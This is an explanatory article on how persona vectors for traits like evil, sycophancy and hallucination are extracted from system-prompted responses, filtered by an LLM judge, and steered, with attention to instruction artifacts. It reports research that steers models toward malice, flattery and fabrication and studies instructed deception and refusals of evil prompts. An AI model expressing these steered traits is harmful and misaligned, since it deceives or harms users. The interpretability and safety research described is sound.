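# Filtering system-prompted responses by judged trait expression when extracting persona vectors

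## How persona vectors are made from system-prompted responses

A persona vector is a direction in a large language model's internal activity that represents a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity on responses that show the trait with its activity on responses that do not. They can then use the vector to measure how active the trait is in a conversation, and to strengthen or weaken the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program led the work, summarizes the method in *Persona vectors* (2025).

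Ordinary chatbots rarely give malicious answers, so the researchers instruct the model to be malicious and, for comparison, to be the opposite. A second model then scores how malicious each answer is, and the researchers discard answers that don't match their instructions. This filter is meant to ensure that the answers used to compute the vector differ in the trait. But those answers also differ in the instructions that produced them, and it is not clear how much of the vector comes from that difference.

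### Activations and differences in means

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

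Activations at a given layer all have the same number of dimensions, so one can average and subtract them. Persona vectors are made with a method called difference in means, which takes the average activation over one set of texts and subtracts the average over another. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the language or typical sentence structure, but keeps every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones.

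A chat model's input is a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, followed by the user's question. The model then writes its response one token at a time. Chen and colleagues compute persona vectors from the activations at these response tokens.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen and colleagues focused on three traits and ran smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. The trait description quoted in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the work for engineers, defines evil as behavior that reflects "clear, harmful intent toward others". Anthropic's article describes sycophancy as insincere flattery, while *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. These definitions differ slightly, because a model can agree with a false claim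 without flattering anyone.

Hallucination means making up false information, and the recipe treats it as a disposition that a prompt can strengthen or weaken. This use of the word is slightly odd, because a hallucination is ordinarily a mistake, and a response written under an instruction to fabricate is arguably closer to fiction.

### From a description to a set of responses

The pipeline starts from a trait's name and a short description of it. Chen and colleagues gave these to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, which wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions, and a rubric for the judge.

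For evil, one prompt in a pair might be "You are an evil AI" and the other "You are a helpful AI". One of the questions is "What is your view on how to treat animals?", which is neutral but can be answered cruelly or kindly. The researchers use twenty of the forty questions to extract the vector and the other twenty to evaluate it, so that they can test it on questions that weren't used to extract it.

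Which model writes the prompts seems to matter little. When *PERSONA* (2026) replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the resulting vectors' average score on a personality benchmark fell only from 9.60 to 9.28.

The content of the negative prompt probably matters more, because the vector runs from the negative-prompted responses to the positive-prompted ones. "You are a helpful AI" describes a normal assistant, so an empathy vector built with it would run from ordinary to warm. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a negative prompt that called for detachment and for dismissing the person's emotional state, so its empathy vector runs from cold to warm. Researchers use the same name for both kinds of vector.

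The model under study then answers each extraction question under each system prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt and question can produce a vicious answer on one try and a refusal on the next. Repeated sampling captures some of that variation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original pipeline draws ten responses for every pairing of a prompt with a question. With five prompts per arm and twenty questions, this makes 1,000 responses in the positive arm, where the prompts ask for the trait, and 1,000 in the negative arm. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pipeline with 200 samples in total, which corresponds to one response per pairing. Later users have used various numbers in between.

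### The judge and the cut at 50

A judge model (GPT-4.1-mini in the original work) scores every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Karny and colleagues state the usual rule, which is to keep positive-arm responses that score above 50 and negative-arm responses that score below 50.

When asked the question about animals under the evil prompt, the model might answer "They should suffer and die", which scores high for evil and is kept. If the model instead declines to play an evil character, the response scores low and is discarded. Under the helpful prompt, "We should treat them with kindness" scores low for evil and is kept. The judge scores only the text, so the model's activations play no part in the filtering decision. The next section discusses how reliable the scores are.

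Filtering rules vary between papers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps positive responses that score 50 or more and negative ones that score 50 or less. Under its rubric, a score of 50 or more means the trait is at least somewhat present, so a negative response that scores exactly 50 passes even though it shows the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues filter on coherence too. They study models at early stages of training, which often produce garbled text, and they consider this filter necessary to get a meaningful direction at all.

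### From the kept responses to a vector

Suppose the filter leaves a set $D^+$ of positive-arm responses and a set $D^-$ of negative-arm responses. Write $h_\ell(x,t)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ on token $t$ of response $x$, and $T_x$ for the response's tokens. The first step averages over the tokens of each response:

$$\bar h_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t \in T_x} h_\ell(x,t)$$

The second averages over responses within each arm and subtracts:

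$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} \bar h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} \bar h_\ell(x)$$

This $v_\ell$ is the persona vector at layer $\ell$. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula. It averages over tokens first, so a long answer about animals counts no more than a short one.

The average leaves out the tokens of the system prompt and the question, but the system prompt still affects it, because a language model computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for example, the response activations come from the full conversation, which begins with the system prompt. The activations on "They should suffer and die" are therefore computed with "You are an evil AI" in the model's input. As a result, the vector can include an instruction artifact, meaning any part that comes from the model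 having been told to show the trait rather than from showing it.

The formula gives one vector per layer, so researchers must choose which one to use. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer to find the one where the vector changed behavior most. Izawa and colleagues report that this was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model for every trait.

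### Steering and projection

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. Steering is also the main check that a vector is related to the trait. When Chen and colleagues added the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. This causal evidence is stronger than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the vector contains only the trait, since a direction that mixed malice with something else could pass the same test.

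Strong steering also damages the text. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell faster when they steered toward extreme traits than when they steered away from them, and that the damage mostly didn't show up in standard knowledge tests. The same $\alpha$ can have a much stronger effect in some models and layers than in others, because the size of activations differs between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the layer being steered.

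Projection leaves the model alone and only takes a reading. For an activation $a$ it is the length of $a$ along the vector:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

A larger $s$ suggests that the trait is more active. To monitor a model, Chen and colleagues measured this projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its response. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the projection predicted how strongly the response would express the trait.

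In a related test, Karny and colleagues had a model write system prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5, and checked whether the projection rose with the level. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, and 34 percent for hallucination. Because the test compared the projection with the requested level and did not use the model's responses, it is good evidence that the vectors pick up requests for a trait but weaker evidence that they pick up the trait itself.

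The other main uses are in training. Adding the vector during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait, and projecting training examples onto the vector can flag those likely to cause it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used persona vectors to steer models toward sycophancy and hallucination, which made rare bad responses common enough to count, and then corrected the count for the steering.

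### The recipe in late 2026

Researchers were still building on this recipe in autumn 2026, usually with small changes. In October, Hahm and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-9B to extract vectors for behaviors such as a preference for owls. They sampled five responses to each of twenty questions under each of five positive and five negative prompts. This gave 500 positive and 500 negative candidates, from which a judge removed the responses that did not follow their prompt. At the best layer and strength, steering produced the intended behavior in all ten test responses for each of the three target behaviors.

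*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, November 2026) extracted vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy to steer several traits at once. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applied the mean-difference pipeline to a chatbot's default assistant character. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) used roles such as "spin doctor" and "whistleblower" instead of traits, and its judge scores each response from 0 to 3 for how fully the model plays the role. The strict filter keeps only responses that score 3, while a lenient version also keeps those that score 2.

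In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) re-extracted eight trait vectors on Qwen3.6-27B and projected training data onto them. Some of the data came from a model instructed to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false. The rest came from a model whose prompt described a world in which the same fact was true. For all seven facts they compared, the first kind of data projected further along the sycophancy vector. They caution that the vector may be picking up the framing rather than a harmful trait, because an instruction to assert a claim without qualification already produces a compliant stance. They had removed the system prompts from the training data, so if they are right, the instruction affected the projection through the wording of the answers.

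### Filtered, unfiltered and prompt-only vectors

The vector described so far is a filtered vector. We need a vector made from prompting without the filter to find out what the filter contributes. Researchers make these unfiltered vectors in two ways.

An unfiltered vector uses the same formula but includes every response. Kocielnik and colleagues built one for risk-taking by crossing five prompt templates with twelve questions and taking one response to each combination, without a judge. The average therefore included responses in which some models said things like "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences", as well as responses that only repeated the adjective in the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the original filter could have removed both kinds.

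The gap between the two vectors follows from arithmetic. Let $p_+$ be the yield of the positive arm, meaning the share of its responses that pass the filter. Let $k_+$ be the average activation of the responses that pass and $d_+$ that of the ones that fail, and define $p_-$, $k_-$ and $d_-$ likewise for the negative arm. Then

$$v_{\text{unfiltered}} - v_{\text{filtered}} = (1-p_+)(d_+ - k_+) - (1-p_-)(d_- - k_-)$$

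If a tenth of the responses to the evil prompts are refusals and the rest pass the filter, skipping the filter moves the positive average a tenth of the way from the evil answers toward the refusals. If nearly all responses pass, the vectors made with and without the filter will normally be almost the same, and the filter can't have removed much of anything, including instruction artifacts.

A prompt-only vector is made without any responses. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) gives the model prompts such as "You are an outgoing, energetic individual" and others that describe a reserved one, records the activation at the last token of each prompt, and takes the difference between the two averages. Kocielnik and colleagues also read most of their other vectors at the final prompt token. The method takes little compute because there are no responses to generate or judge. But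 the activations are recorded before the model has acted on the trait description, so the vector is the same whether the model would go on to comply or refuse.

Filtered and unfiltered vectors share their prompts, questions and token positions, so any difference between them comes from discarding responses. A filtered vector and a prompt-only vector also differ in where the researchers read the activations and whether the model had written anything by then. If the filtered vector steers better than the prompt-only one, the reason may be the response text rather than the filtering. To find out, researchers need to compare it with an unfiltered vector made from the same set of responses before any were discarded.

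## What the judge's score measures

Whether discarding responses improves a persona vector depends first on how good the judge's scores are. If the judge often mistakes ordinary answers for evil ones, the two groups of responses stay mixed after filtering. The vector will also tilt toward one style of evil if the judge consistently scores that style higher.

### How the judge arrives at a number

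In the template that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, the judge receives a text prompt containing the trait's name, the question and the response. It returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present), or the word "REFUSAL" if the model refused. A separate prompt produces a coherence score, which measures only whether the text makes sense in context. Neither prompt includes the instructions that produced the response.

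*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a two-sided scale, on which each trait has two opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. A score of 0 means that the response strongly reflects one pole, 100 the other, and 50 neither. A plain, helpful reply about animals would therefore score near 0 on a one-sided scale for evil, but near 50 on a two-sided scale from kind to cruel. To pass a cut at 50, a negative-arm response only has to show little of the trait on the one-sided scale, but has to lean toward the opposite pole on the two-sided scale.

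The simplest way to get a score is to let the judge write a number. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, and Geng and colleagues use those probabilities. Their score is the average of all the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by how likely each one was:

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{100} k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the judge's probability for the number $k$, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to 80, 0.2 each to 70 and 90, and 0.1 to 20. The score is then 40 + 14 + 18 + 2 = 74, whereas taking the most likely number would give 80.

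Averaging removes the randomness of sampling a single score, and it sometimes changes which responses the filter keeps. If the judge assigns probability 0.55 to a score of 40 and 0.45 to a score of 70, the average is 53.5, so the response passes a cutoff of 50 even though the most likely score is below it. The average also hides how the probability is spread across scores. An average of 50 can mean that the trait is moderately present, or that the judge split its probability evenly between 0 and 100, perhaps because a cruel speech could be a parody.

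### Where to draw the line

Some researchers use stricter rules than the usual cut at 50. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) had GPT-4o score both the trait and coherence, and required at least 50 on each. Geng and colleagues kept only responses that scored above 70 for one pole or below 30 for the other. The table applies the three rules to four invented responses from a positive arm.

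| Trait score | Coherence score | Cut at 50 | Cut at 50, coherence at least 50 | Cut at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 95 | keep | keep | keep |
| 80 | 30 | keep | discard | keep |
| 58 | 90 | keep | keep | discard |
| 12 | 98 | discard | discard | discard |

The plain cut at 50 keeps the most data, but it treats 49 and 51 as opposites, and no judge is precise enough for that. Geng and colleagues consider judge scores unreliable at fine resolution, so they use them only to sort responses into three coarse groups. With the middle group removed, only a scoring error of more than 40 points can move a response from one pole's group to the other's. This leaves fewer responses, and a later section covers how stricter cuts affect the vector.

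A coherence requirement filters out text that makes no sense, even if it is full of malicious words. It doesn't make the trait score more accurate.

Some researchers also choose the judge to reduce bias. Karny and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write the prompts and a Llama model to write the responses, then picked GPT-4.1-mini as judge because it came from a different provider. Their stated reason was to keep Haiku from evaluating its own responses, but Llama wrote the responses, so the choice actually separates the judge from the model that wrote the prompts. This is still useful because a model that wrote the prompts might favor the version of the trait it had described in them. The original recipe separates the two less completely. Claude wrote both the prompts and the rubric, so any quirk in how it defined evil could reach the judge through the rubric.

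### How well the judge agrees with people

Geng and colleagues ran the most informative human check, as part of a study of whether a language model organizes personality traits the way people do. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. To collect the model's responses, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be one of those characters, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and gave it a situation to react to.

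Each trait has two poles, which take the place of the positive and negative arms. For each pole, the researchers collected 150 candidate responses by making three attempts at every combination of ten situations and five characters. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses, and the researchers kept the 385 of 414 traits that had at least ten passing responses at each pole.

To test the filter, four colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers annotated 100 responses from ten randomly chosen traits. For each response, they chose which pole of the trait it expressed or answered "hard to tell", without knowing which pole the prompt had asked for or how the judge had scored the response. The most common answer counted as the human verdict.

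The annotators judged that 79 percent of the responses the filter kept matched the prompted pole (its precision), 15 percent were ambiguous, and 6 percent matched the opposite pole. The filter kept 82 percent of the responses in which the annotators saw the prompted pole (its recall) and 37 percent of those in which they didn't.

These rates imply that about 63 of the 100 responses matched their prompt before filtering, so the filter raised the matching share to about 79 percent. The gain in the full data is probably smaller, because the researchers made sure the sample contained at least one response per trait that the judge had scored toward the wrong pole. Such responses were rare, so including extra ones makes the unfiltered set look worse than it was.

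Some of the shortfall comes from the task rather than the judge. The annotators agreed with one another on 76 percent of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73 percent, so it did about as well as another annotator. Replacing the judge with one person would probably not give a much cleaner set of responses.

What these errors do to a vector depends on whether they follow a pattern. Imagine that matching responses lie at $+u$ from a neutral midpoint, opposite ones at $-u$, and ambiguous ones at the midpoint itself. The kept responses at one pole then average

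$$0.79u - 0.06u = 0.73u$$

If the same happens at the other pole, the vector points in the same direction as one made with a perfect filter but is 27 percent shorter. This does little harm, since researchers choose the steering strength separately. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they change the vector's direction. If the judge passes neutral responses mainly when their language is dramatic, the vector will partly represent dramatic language, and collecting more responses won't fix this. The human check measured how often the judge was wrong but didn't test for such patterns.

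There is weak evidence that judge errors matter in practice. Geng and colleagues found that traits with a wider gap between the scores for their two poles also matched the human data better, with a correlation of 0.31. They consider this consistent with noisy judging weakening the signal, but the same correlation would appear if the model acted out some traits more clearly than others.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares deception that a prompt asks for with deception that it doesn't. Its GPT-4.1-mini judge had a narrower task, scoring responses for fabrication (asserting something false) and omission (leaving out something relevant). Luikham checked the judge by hand-labeling 120 responses. The human and judge ratings were on the same side of 50 for 85 percent of the fabrication scores and 82 percent of the omission scores. These figures are higher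 than Geng's 73 percent, but they come from a single human rater, and two categories are easier to agree on than three.

Agreement was lower for less fluent text. It was 86 to 87 percent for responses written with no steering or moderate steering, and 73 percent under the strongest steering, where the text began to break down. The judge also scored broken text higher than the human did, averaging 50 against the human's 24 among responses with coherence ratings below 90. A filter that requires a coherence score of 50 may therefore keep text that a person would call barely coherent. This matters little for modern chatbots answering simple questions, but more for the early training checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues study.

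### Responses that are hard to score

Agreement rates are averages, and some responses are much harder to judge than others. One evaluation question in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study is about how to get ahead quickly in a career. One response might be a theatrical speech about crushing every rival. Another might suggest, in a friendly tone, keeping a colleague's safety complaint from the manager. The friendly response could do more damage, but it contains no open malice, and the study defines evil as seeking to harm people "out of malice". A judge that follows this definition has good reason to score the speech higher.

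The filter also keeps responses that don't sound like a villain's, though. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort steered responses with evil scores above 50 by motive, using categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. The most common was instrumental evil, or harming people as a means to some other end, such as taking the cash from a lost wallet before returning it. This is reassuring about the responses that scored above 50, but the analysis excluded the rest, so it doesn't show how much subtle harm scored lower.

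Sycophancy is harder to judge because it depends on something outside the response. In one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' questions, a friend who believes a new business idea is brilliant asks whether it is, without describing it. "Yes, it's brilliant" could be flattery or an honest opinion, and the judge can't tell which from the text.

The recipe scores each response separately, so a filter for sycophancy may partly select for warmth and enthusiasm. A better test would be to ask about the same idea twice, once on behalf of a friend who loves it and once on behalf of a friend who doubts it, and check whether the verdict changes. In Luikham's check, a judge did confuse neighboring traits. In nine scenarios it scored omission below 50 when the human scored it above 50, mostly because the response also contained a fabrication and the judge treated the two as mutually exclusive.

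Scoring hallucination requires knowledge that the judge may not have. If a response cites a 1974 study of bee navigation, the judge has to determine whether the study exists, and a fluent invention looks just like an accurate answer. The usual method gives the judge no reference to check against. Luikham's judge had an easier task because every scenario stated the relevant fact, which it could compare with the response.

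This may help explain why hallucination had the weakest of the eight vectors that Karny and colleagues tested. They suggest the behavior is difficult to elicit consistently. A judge that misses fabrications would also weaken the vector, because it would discard successful ones from the positive arm and let accidental ones into the negative arm. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

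More information would help the judge in all of these cases, but it would not help distinguish a model that is obeying an instruction from one that is disposed to behave that way. A model that writes "They should suffer and die" because its prompt demanded cruelty produces the same words as one that writes it unasked, and the judge gives both the same score. A high score is good evidence that a response shows the trait, but not of why the model wrote it. Geng's annotators also saw only the situation and the response, so their agreement with the judge has no bearing on why the model wrote it.

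### When one judge both selects and grades

The same judge often selects the responses used to compute the vector and later scores the steered model's responses, which makes the evaluation circular. If the judge overrates exclamation marks, the filter keeps excited responses, the vector captures excitement, and the steered model writes excitedly. The judge then gives these responses high scores, and the vector appears to work better than it does.

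A second judge can reveal whether a score reflects the first judge's preferences, provided it doesn't share them. *PERSONA* tested vectors for ten personality traits at four steering strengths, and had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same outputs. Trait scores from all three judges rose with steering strength, so the upward trend is not specific to one judge.

Additional judges can also fail to support a result. *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares a method for steering a trait to a chosen level with the established method of contrastive activation addition. Three additional judges scored both methods' outputs on 17 combinations of trait and target level. All three rated the new method's text as more coherent, by 12 to 16 points, but none found a clear advantage in how closely the outputs matched the target level.

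Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the judge in both of its roles. They repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini and kept the prompts, thresholds and steering settings the same. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was at least 0.93 for all four traits. By contrast, evil vectors that they extracted from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another. The method of eliciting the trait therefore affected the vectors far more than the choice between these two judges.

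That stability may depend partly on how many pairs the judges reject. With character descriptions, 72 percent of the generated pairs passed the filter, and the evil vectors extracted using the two judges had a similarity of 0.99. With stories, 28 percent passed and the similarity was 0.98. With dialogues, 14 percent passed and the similarity was 0.93. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the choice of judge to matter more when the judges reject more pairs.

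Replacing the judge doesn't fully remove the circularity, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also scored the outputs of vectors it had helped to select. A cleaner design would filter with one judge and evaluate with the other, though the result would probably have been similar, since the two judges' vectors were nearly identical. Swapping judges can't rule out a bias that they share. Language models train on much of the same text, so they may all give higher evil scores to responses that sound like a film villain. Detecting a shared bias requires human ratings of the steered outputs, ideally from people who don't know which outputs were steered.

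Selection can inflate results more directly when researchers score only what passed the filter. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, although their filter removes vectors rather than responses. They train a small network to split a steering vector into 16 candidate components, and use language-model judges to keep those with a recognizable and relevant effect. Then they measure how consistent each remaining component's effect is across prompts.

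As a control, the researchers skipped the training, randomly picked 16 differences between individual activations, and applied the same filter. The random differences that passed were more consistent than the ordinary difference-in-means vector in five of the seven settings where any passed. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from the filter, which had selected for consistency before the researchers measured it. The trained components still beat the random ones in six of those seven settings, and 36 trained components passed in total, compared with 13 random ones.

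Persona vectors are less exposed to this problem because the steered responses answer separate questions and researchers normally score all of them. The judge's preferences still affect both selection and evaluation, and the most convincing way to remove this overlap is to test the vectors against data that the judge had no part in.

Geng and colleagues did this with the quiz ratings. For every pair of traits, they calculated how similar the two vectors were and how similarly people had rated characters on the two traits. Across 73,920 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.77. The judge's agreement with its own selections can't explain that result, so the filtered vectors must contain a good deal of what people mean by these traits, despite the imperfect filter. But the correlation describes the whole set, and individual vectors can still be poor. For aloof versus obsessed, the vector's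 relations to the other traits didn't match the human pattern at all.

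## What counts as an instruction-following artifact

The judge gives an instructed response and a spontaneous one the same score if their words are the same, but the activations that produced them may differ. Whether filtering helps depends on which part of a persona vector counts as an artifact.

### Defining the artifact

Imagine a second set of responses to the same questions. They show the trait, or its absence, just as strongly as the filtered ones, but the model wrote them without any instruction about it. Let $v$ be the ordinary persona vector and $v^*$ the vector computed from this second set. The instruction artifact is the difference:

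$$a = v - v^*$$

By this definition, a feature belongs to the trait if it also appears when the behavior is spontaneous. Researchers can't often compute $v^*$, because ordinary chatbots rarely show malice without being told to. A later section covers Luikham's comparison for deception.

For other traits, one has to look for the artifact inside $v$ itself. Suppose we take the finished responses and run the model over them again without the system prompt. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the average activations this gives for the positive and negative arms, and let $C^+$ and $C^-$ be the average amounts by which the system prompts shift the activations on the same text. Then

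$$v = (T^+ - T^-) + (C^+ - C^-)$$

The two brackets don't cleanly separate the trait from the artifact. The first can include some of the artifact, because the instruction can leave marks on the text itself, such as a villain's theatrical tone. The second may include some of the trait, since a prompt that demands malice could activate malice more strongly than the words of the answer do.

The usual checks on persona vectors don't separate the trait from the instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their vectors with random directions and with vectors made from the same responses after shuffling the labels for which arm each came from. The real vectors changed the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as these controls. But shuffling puts responses to both evil and kind instructions in each group, so it removes the difference in instructions along with the difference in the trait. The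 result shows that the labels matter, but both the trait and the instruction vary with them.

### Wording, role-play, style and refusal

An instruction can affect the vector in at least four ways, and each calls for a different check.

The simplest artifact comes from the wording of the prompt. While the model writes about animals, it can still draw on the words "You are an evil AI" in its prompt, and its activations may represent "evil" as a topic. A vector with this component would respond to any text about evil, including a student's essay on *Macbeth*. Projecting activations from such harmless texts onto the vector would reveal the component, as would rewording the prompts and checking whether the vector changes.

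Geng and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt, which named only the trait, only a fictional character known for it, or both. For the 220 traits where all three worked, the relations among the vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.635, 0.707 and 0.775 respectively. The character-only prompts never mention the trait, so the trait word alone can't explain the vectors' structure. But a character's name is also part of the wording, and it affects the vectors. When the researchers used different pairs of characters for the same trait, the vectors had a median correlation of only 0.595. They average over up to five characters per pole, which should dilute each character's peculiarities.

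A direction that predicts a model's behavior can reflect little more than features of the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used a model's activations to predict which of its conflicting instructions it would follow. A difference-in-means direction, the kind persona vectors use, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81. A classifier given only basic facts about the prompt, such as the type of constraint in dispute, reached 0.80. Two other methods for finding a direction reached 0.92 and 0.97, so the activations do seem to contain more than those basic facts, but the difference-in-means direction could have captured little else.

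A second possible component is the state of playing a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and used a judge to discard responses that didn't sufficiently express the character. They averaged the activations from the remaining responses into one vector per character and found the axis along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, this axis ran from fantastical characters such as a bard or a ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant character lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end. Steering the models away from that end made them take on other identities more readily, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking.

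A prompt that asks for evil may push the model along this axis simply because it asks for a character other than the default. The resulting evil vector would then also respond to harmless role-play, such as a model playing a cheerful pirate, and projecting such role-play onto it would show this. But overlap with the axis doesn't prove there is an artifact, because malice is unlike the default Assistant whether or not a prompt asks for it. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the leading axis ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Even $v^*$ would therefore probably point partly away from the Assistant, and only overlap beyond that counts as an artifact.

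Exaggerated style differs from these two because it is visible in the response. A model instructed to be evil may announce its cruelty, while a spontaneously harmful model may give bad advice in a friendly tone. In that case, the instruction has changed how the trait looks as well as whether it appears. To detect this, researchers could have people rate responses separately for harm and theatricality, then recompute the vector from positive-arm responses that are equally harmful but less theatrical. If the new vector points in a very different direction, style made up much of the original. Theatricality can be a real part of the trait, so the aim is to match the style of spontaneous behavior rather than remove all drama.

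Refusal in one arm is the easiest component to recognize, because counting the refusals in each arm reveals it. If a model refuses the evil prompts far more often than the helpful ones, the unfiltered "evil" vector partly represents declining to be evil. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes an extreme case in which gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, leaving the positive arm empty. The wording of the instruction also matters. Geng and colleagues got too few usable responses at the harmful pole for 18 of 54 morally loaded traits when the prompt named only the trait, but for none of them when it also named a character.

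### Directions for instructions

These possibilities matter more if instructions leave a consistent trace in the activations, and older work on steering suggests that they do. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) paired each request with a copy that added an instruction, for example to format the answer as JSON (a data format). They averaged the difference between the two inputs' last-token activations over many requests to get one vector per instruction. Then they added the vector to the activations while the model answered new requests that didn't contain the instruction. Across four models, the share of answers that met the format requirement rose from about 10 percent to about 30 percent.

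They also looked at which tokens each vector made more likely. The vector for answering in German raised the probability of common German words such as "die" and "im", which a model needs to follow the instruction. The vector for writing in lowercase raised the probability of "lower" and "lowest", which are closer to the wording of the instruction than to lowercase writing. This check shows only a little of what the vectors contain, but it suggests that the same method can produce a vector that mostly represents the behavior for one instruction and a vector that mostly represents the request for another.

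Each of these vectors belongs to a particular instruction. There may also be a direction for following instructions in general, and Zeng (2025) found a candidate by accident in *Who is In Charge?*. The experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two contradictory demands. In some prompts, the system prompt contradicted the user. In others, both demands came from the user, but one was presented as having majority support. The model followed the majority much more than it followed the system prompt. To make it follow its system prompt more, Zeng subtracted the average activation for the system-prompt conflicts from the average for the majority conflicts and steered with the result.

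Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. In one test, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. The answer contained 4 uses at a steering strength of 2 and 20 at a strength of 8. When the two instructions were swapped, the answer at a strength of 8 contained 339 uses, so the model followed the user.

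This is weak evidence. A vector that only made the model repeat itself would produce the same counts, and the answer with 339 uses mostly repeated one garbled phrase about being a genius. The evaluation also relied on a few case studies, and in one word-count test a random vector of the same size shortened the answers too.

Some evidence also counts against a single direction of this kind. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) on nine tasks in three models. Probes trained on one task transferred poorly to others, and the transfer was mostly between tasks that needed similar skills. They conclude that models combine many separate skills rather than run one general process for checking constraints. If they are right, the artifact in an evil vector may have little in common with the artifact in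 a sycophancy vector, and averaging vectors over many traits won't reveal either one. Role-play could still be an exception, since Lu and colleagues found much the same leading axis in three different models.

### One-sided and two-sided contrasts

How much of the artifact ends up in the vector also depends on what the researchers subtract. They can compare responses under an instruction for the trait with responses under no instruction (a one-sided contrast) or with responses under an instruction for the opposite trait (a two-sided contrast).

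As a rough model, suppose an instruction shifts the average activation by the sum of three amounts: $t$ for the trait, $g$ for following an instruction about character at all, and $w$ for the particular wording. A one-sided contrast keeps everything:

$$v_{\text{one}} = t^+ + g^+ + w^+$$

A two-sided contrast subtracts the shifts in the negative arm:

$$v_{\text{two}} = (t^+ - t^-) + (g^+ - g^-) + (w^+ - w^-)$$

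If both prompts put the model equally deep into a role, $g^+$ and $g^-$ cancel. The wording doesn't cancel, because the prompts ask for different things, so something like "told to be cruel and not kind" remains. This is harder to deal with than the general component because it has the same contrast as the trait. It is also present in every positive-arm response and absent from every negative-arm one, however well the response shows the trait.

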